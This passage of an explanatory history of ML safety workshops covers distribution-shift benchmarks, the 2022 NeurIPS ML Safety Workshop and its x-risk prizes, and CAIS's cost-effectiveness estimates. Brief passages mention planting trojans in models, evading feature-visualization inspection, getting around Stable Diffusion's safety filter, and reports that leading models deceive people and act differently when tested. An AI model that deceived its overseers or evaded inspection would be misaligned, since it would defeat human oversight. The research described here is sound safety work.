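Most methods did no better than training on labeled data alone, but Noisy Student (self-training) and SwAV (self-supervision) helped on the tumor images and on satellite images. The results were therefore less uniform than the abstract of the talk suggests. The table shows scores in the new setting, with accuracy in percent in the first two columns and, in the last, a score out of 100 that weights rare and common species equally.

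| Training method | Tumor images, new hospital | Satellite images, worst region | Wildlife photos, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled data only | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Pseudo-Label (self-training) | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 |
| Noisy Student (self-training) | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV (self-supervision) | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| Extra data with its true labels | not tested | 58.7 | 44.0 |

Even the figure in the first row for tumors is well above the original benchmark's 70.3%. Sagawa and colleagues had randomly altered the training images, including their colors, which imitates differences in staining. In the last row, they gave the model the true labels of the extra images, and it did far better than with any method that didn't use them. Most of the same methods had beaten standard training on an older test, which trains a model on photographs and tests it on sketches, so success on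 that test was a poor guide to these more realistic shifts.

Later research also found uneven gains. *Connect Later* (2024) reported that pretraining with SwAV raised accuracy on the tumor images from 65.2% to 91.4% but the wildlife score only from 30.4 to 31.2. It suggests this is because the standard ways of altering images during pretraining make some domains look alike but leave others very different.

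Models have also grown since WILDS 2.0. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data for many uses. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) describes recent methods for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. These methods combine foundation models with labeled synthetic images and unlabeled real ones, and their results come very close to those of training on fully labeled real images.

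Progress in pathology has been slower. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten foundation models and found that their internal representations predicted an image's medical center more accurately than the cancer it showed. As a result, the models confused different cancers from the same center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes a larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, who tested 20 models and found none fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust, but correcting for staining and other differences between centers did not remove the drop in accuracy.

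The original tumor benchmark is still difficult for ordinary training. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a standard classifier network trained from scratch reached 96.6% at the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at two others. This result doesn't show how well the best current methods would do, but *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports that the shift between these hospitals persists with strong pretrained models.

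### Security and trustworthiness

Other workshops concentrated on deliberate attacks. ICLR held *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* online on 7 May 2021. Its organizers were Xinyun Chen, Cihang Xie, Ali Shafahi, Bo Li, Ding Zhao, Tom Goldstein and Dawn Song. They wanted to connect security researchers, who study worst-case attacks, with safety researchers, who study constraints that a system must never violate, such as that a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians.

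The organizers also invited work on "futuristic concerns about AI safety" in ICLR's *Call for Papers*, but most of the 50 papers were about attacks and defenses. One of the few exceptions, by Hendrycks and four co-authors, was about moral scenarios for AI agents. The best paper, according to ICLR (2021), was on fair and robust federated learning, and the runner-up introduced RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to adversarial examples.

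New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning met at ICML in Baltimore on 22 July 2022. ICML's *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) lists the organizers as Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Dongxiao Zhu, Eric Wong, Kathrin Grosse, Hima Lakkaraju and Sanmi Koyejo. They accepted regular papers and two-page papers on speculative ideas. Some of the research went beyond doctored images, including *Self-Destructing Models*, which was about making foundation models harder to adapt to harmful uses. On 9 December 2022, the online NeurIPS workshop Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning covered attacks together with privacy, fairness and transparency.

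### Does this work count as AI safety?

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated research areas by how much they would help prevent human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness got 1 out of 10, and agent foundations, the theory of how rational agents reason and decide, got 3. Critch also rated how neglected each area was, and gave robustness 5 for 2015, 3 for 2020 and a projected 1 for 2030. On this view, companies already have enough reason to make products that work in new conditions, so a researcher worried about extinction can do more good elsewhere. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

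Hendrycks, who co-organized all three editions of the ICML series, takes the opposite view. In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks doubted that any single solution would make advanced AI safe and recommended reducing the risk in many ways at once, including through technical work on robustness. In an online post, Hendrycks and a co-author listed adversarial robustness among the areas relevant to existential risk. They added that an earlier academic paper on the same problems had not fully discussed that risk because much of its audience would not have been receptive. If a workshop's call for papers doesn't mention existential risk, that is therefore only weak evidence about why the organizers held the workshop.

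The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $3,000 for the ICLR workshop as part of its program on potential risks from advanced AI, according to Good Ventures' *International Conference on Learning Representations*. The money paid for prizes and conference registrations.

The pathology results weaken one part of Critch's case, because medical models still fall short at new hospitals after years in which their developers had every reason to make them work there. But altering colors to imitate a different stain does little to explain how a more capable system might come to pursue the wrong goal. The argument that robustness research helps protect against extinction is stronger for work on agents' goals, such as the 2021 poster on objective robustness. It is also stronger for defenses against systems that exploit errors in their own reward functions, a link that panelists at Safe ML had drawn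 in 2019.

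## The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety met online on 9 December 2022, the last day of NeurIPS's virtual week. NeurIPS lists Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini as organizers. At least four of them had organized or spoken at earlier workshops on related topics. Krakovna, for example, had helped organize Safe ML, and Hendrycks the ICML series on robustness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, counted the workshop among its programs and gave out the workshop's prizes.

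Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh spoke on the panel, according to NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022). That recording is dated 2 December, but the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* confirms that the workshop took place on 9 December.

### Four areas of ML safety

The organizers took their program from a paper that three of them had written with John Schulman of OpenAI. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined ML safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from events that are individually rare. The paper divided the field into four areas:

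- Robustness covers unusual events as well as attacks. A self-driving car has to stop at stop signs, but not at one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.
- Monitoring means detecting misuse, unusual inputs and hidden behavior. For example, an attacker could plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, in a face recognition system so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry.
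- Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, although those values are hard to specify.
- Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI. The workshop's examples were defending against cyberattacks, helping public servants make decisions and making cooperation easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues had called the fourth area "external safety" in an earlier version of the paper.

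They gave several reasons to start early. A report for the US Department of Defense had found that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. Solutions also need time to be tested. Mathematicians accepted a proof of the four color theorem for years before one of them found the flaw. And competition can push companies to take shortcuts, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people.

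Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper was meant for machine learning researchers in general. The problems needed thousands of people, so the discussion had to reach beyond effective altruism, the small movement where much of it was taking place. He wanted more than a third of all machine learning researchers to work on safety.

### From robustness to existential risk

In June 2022, six months before the workshop, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected the four areas to existential risk. They began with a formula from risk analysis:

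Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. The owners of a chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In AI, robustness makes a system less vulnerable, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, and alignment makes the model itself less hazardous. Systemic safety can affect all three factors.

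Hendrycks and Mazeika also explained why they wanted more reliability than a product normally needs. They measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Most products reach a point where failures are rare enough, but even one existential catastrophe would prevent everything that would have followed, so each further nine remains valuable. In a simple model where catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, one more nine makes civilization last ten times as long on average.

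This is a partial answer to Critch, who had rated robustness research low because companies already have reasons to do it. A company can stop improving robustness once its product sells, but the rare failures that remain may matter most. The argument helps only if those failures could lead to extinction, which Critch doubted more than he doubted the value of reliability. The two sides had similar views on which research was neglected. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave adversarial robustness the lowest of three ratings for neglectedness, and the highest to honesty in AI systems and to "power aversion", which means training systems not to seek power.

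### The prizes

The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, according to the ML Safety Newsletter, and submissions were due by 30 September. Half the money was for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their research could help reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The discussion had to explain adequately how the work related to existential risk, and to engage with existing arguments for that risk or with strategies for reducing it. The same issue of the newsletter also advertised a $625,000 competition in forecasting world events and $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks at which larger language models do worse.

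Hendrycks and Mazeika had published a form, the x-risk sheet, that shows what an analysis could contain. Some of its 15 questions require short answers, such as a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Others are boxes to tick for possible weaknesses, for example if a method depends heavily on human reliability or makes a system less commercially useful. The second half deals with general capabilities, because research that makes AI safer may also make it more powerful. Authors have to explain why their work improves safety more than capabilities, and name one way in which it could bring existential risks closer.

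Researchers who had to write broader impact statements in 2020 had wanted examples, and Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied five completed sheets. Their form is also much more specific than the 2020 NeurIPS rule, and the workshop's analyses were voluntary. But an author competing for money has a reason to exaggerate a paper's importance, and the first question on the sheet asks how the work is "intended to reduce existential risks", which assumes that it is. The question about drawbacks only partly offsets this.

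One of the best-paper awards went to *All's Well That Ends Well* by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, all at Oxford. They studied side effects in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If the system is rewarded only for finishing a task, damage it causes along the way doesn't reduce its reward. They added penalties based on how much the system's actions change its surroundings, and designed them so that it could still complete the task.

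### Was it the first of its kind?

The organizers announced the event as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. Long-term safety had already been on the program of Safe ML in 2019 and in the call for papers of the ICLR security workshop in 2021. The organizers' narrower claim is still plausible, because Krakovna's report on Safe ML does not mention existential risk and neither earlier workshop offered money for discussing it.

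The emphasis on existential risk was less visible at the conference itself. The description published by NeurIPS refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but never uses the word "existential". Someone who found the workshop in the conference program could have taken it for another meeting on reliable machine learning. Authors learned from the prize announcement that half the money was for writing about existential risk.

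### What researchers presented

*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter issued on the day of the workshop, summarizes 15 of the papers. At least five concern attacks on models or ways around their safeguards, and about as many concern alignment. The newsletter's writers chose the papers that interested them most, so alignment work may have been a smaller share of the full program.

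"Interpretability in the Wild" explains how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. In "Ana and Ben went to the library, and Ben gave a book to", the next word should be "Ana". The researchers found a circuit, a group of components inside the model that work together on this task. Some of these components, called name mover heads, copy the right name to the model's output. A method like this could one day let people check how a model reaches an answer instead of judging it only by its answers, but finding the circuit for one narrow task is a long way from understanding a whole model.

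Another paper described a way to alter a network so that it evades inspection by feature visualization, which produces images showing what a part of a network responds to. If a developer can do this on purpose, an inspector cannot assume that a network is harmless because its images look harmless.

A third team tested debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. In the experiment, debate did not help people answer questions better. The newsletter described this as a setback for debate as a general alignment strategy, but added that the paper went deeper than its summary. The result does not rule out that other formats or better debaters could help.

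Skalse and Abate, two of the prizewinners, had a second paper, which gave counterexamples to the common assumption that any goal can be expressed as maximizing a reward. One was the instruction that a system should always be able to return to its starting state. A reward can't express this because it depends on what the system does, not on what it could do. Other papers examined the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which covered only 17 concepts and was easy to get around, and whether malware writers could fool language models trained to detect their programs.

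### CAIS's estimate of the benefit

In July 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, which estimates the workshop's value and compares the workshop with other field-building programs. Such programs try to bring more people into a research area or to steer their work.

The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of research (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a research scientist of average ability in the field, who is at peak productivity, stays in AI, does the work now and chooses a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The model adjusts all other work up or down. For each participant it computes

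QARYs = e × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · s(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

Here e is the value of the person's job compared with a research scientist's, and a is their ability. Inside the integral, h is the amount of research they do, r is its relevance, p is their productivity, d is the discount for later work, and s is the probability that they still work in AI. The benefit of a program is the total with it minus the total without it.

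CAIS began with a hypothetical program that costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers. Each has a 60-year career and, because of the program, a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Every other factor is 1. Each researcher then adds 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the program adds 100 × 0.6 = 60. Dividing by $0.1 million gives 600 QARYs per $1 million.

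For the real workshop, CAIS used a budget of $110,000, including $100,000 for prizes, and then replaced the invented values step by step.

| Factors included so far | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 340 | 3,100 |
| Job | 710 | 6,500 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 5,200 | 47,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, discount for later work | 360 | 3,300 |

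At 0.6 QARYs each, the first figure corresponds to about 570 participants. The second is higher because CAIS counted an hour of a professor's time as ten hours of a research scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time as a tenth of a research scientist's hour. The large jump in the third row comes from relevance, since CAIS assumed everyone had average ability. The hypothetical program raised the average relevance of research by 0.01, but CAIS assumed lasting increases of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 for the real events.

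The last step reduces the benefit by more than 90%, mostly by discounting future research. CAIS treated research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, reasoning that new fields often grow exponentially and early work influences everything that follows. At that rate, 60 years of steady research is worth about as much as four and a half years of research done today. People who think the best safety research requires more advanced models would choose a different rate, but CAIS found that the discount did not change the ranking of these programs.

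### Comparison with a social event and a competition

CAIS used the same model for two other events at NeurIPS 2022. The ML Safety Social was an informal meeting in Room 394 for people interested in AI safety, with suggested topics such as interpretability and AI policy. NeurIPS (2022) lists its organizers as Orpheus Lummis, Joshua Clymer and David Krueger, who had spoken at Safe ML. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition with $50,000 in prizes in which researchers tried to identify neural networks that contained hidden behavior designed to be hard to find.

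| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop with $75,000 less in prizes (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One year of a talented scientist's research on trojans (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social's estimated cost-effectiveness is much higher because it cost about $15 per participant, compared with about $200 for the workshop. A bigger budget would not attract many more people to a social, so CAIS did not conclude that it should hold only socials. The Trojan Detection Challenge was estimated to be less cost-effective than the workshop, partly because many of its participants were engineers. In the model, an engineer's time is worth a tenth of a scientist's, and taking part does not change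 an engineer's later research.

Comparison with a hypothetical cheaper workshop suggests that the prizes were too large. The extra $75,000 adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the average for the whole event. This calculation relies on CAIS's guess about how many people would have submitted papers for smaller prizes. It also doesn't show whether the money for risk analyses did more good than the money for best papers.

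### How far to trust the numbers

CAIS was evaluating its own program, and Hendrycks, who had organized the workshop, gave the modelers some guidance. They wrote that most of their assumptions came "second-hand following a short moment of thought", and staff then adjusted them for consistency. The modelers counted anyone who followed at least one complete presentation as attending the workshop, and anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as attending the social. Both counts were very rough estimates.

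The estimates depend most on the relevance of people's research, which is also the input with the weakest support. CAIS asked people with experience of such programs what they believed participants had worked on before and would work on afterward, but did not check anyone's publications. It then applied its own weights, which value research on trojans 10 times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research on power aversion 100 times as much. The modelers acknowledged that a program's estimated benefit could differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance. The difference between 3,300 QARYs per $1 million for the workshop and 170 for funding a scientist is small compared with that uncertainty.

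Online commenters questioned the estimated effects on participants. One had read the code but was not sure of having fully understood it. This commenter calculated that the social raised the relevance of an average attendee's research by 25%, from 0.206 to 0.2574, which seemed like a lot for one social event. The commenter also noticed that one part of the calculation appeared to use 400 attendees and another an average of about 312. A second commenter asked how CAIS had arrived at the number of researchers who changed direction.

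The modelers told the second commenter that they had relied on practitioners' beliefs, which was "far from a perfect process", and that they would prefer to survey participants before and after an event. They added that the ranking did not depend much on these beliefs, because the programs' assumed effects on relevance differed only about 2-fold, while their costs per participant differed about 20-fold. The commenter replied that this would not hold if workshops actually changed the direction of a hundred times as many people as socials did, and still wanted to know why the practitioners believed what they did.

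The objection is sound. The modelers showed that the ranking follows from their assumptions, but the dispute is over their assumption that the programs have similar effects. A five-minute visit to a social and weeks spent writing a paper with a risk analysis could easily differ in their effects by more than a factor of 2. The model also assumes that authors did not choose more relevant topics in order to enter the workshop, so nearly all of its estimated benefit comes from changes in what people did later. Comparing participants' publications before and after 2022 with those of similar researchers who did not take part would test directly for such changes, and the modelers recommended a comparison of this kind for future evaluations.

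### Later safety workshops

Safety remained a workshop topic at NeurIPS, sometimes in more specialized forms. *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*, held in San Diego in 2025, dealt only with the risk that tools that speed up drug discovery and protein engineering could also help someone design a pathogen or toxin. In 2022 this would have been one topic among many under monitoring or systemic safety.

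FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 300 researchers also met just before NeurIPS at a workshop outside the official program. They discussed evidence that leading AI models already deceive people and behave differently when they are being tested, ways to control such models, and how to argue that a system is safe enough to use. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Eval Eval Coalition announced a full-day workshop on testing AI, to be held on 8 December 2025. The institute had helped review 445 tests of language models and found that popular tests often do not reliably measure what their designers intended.
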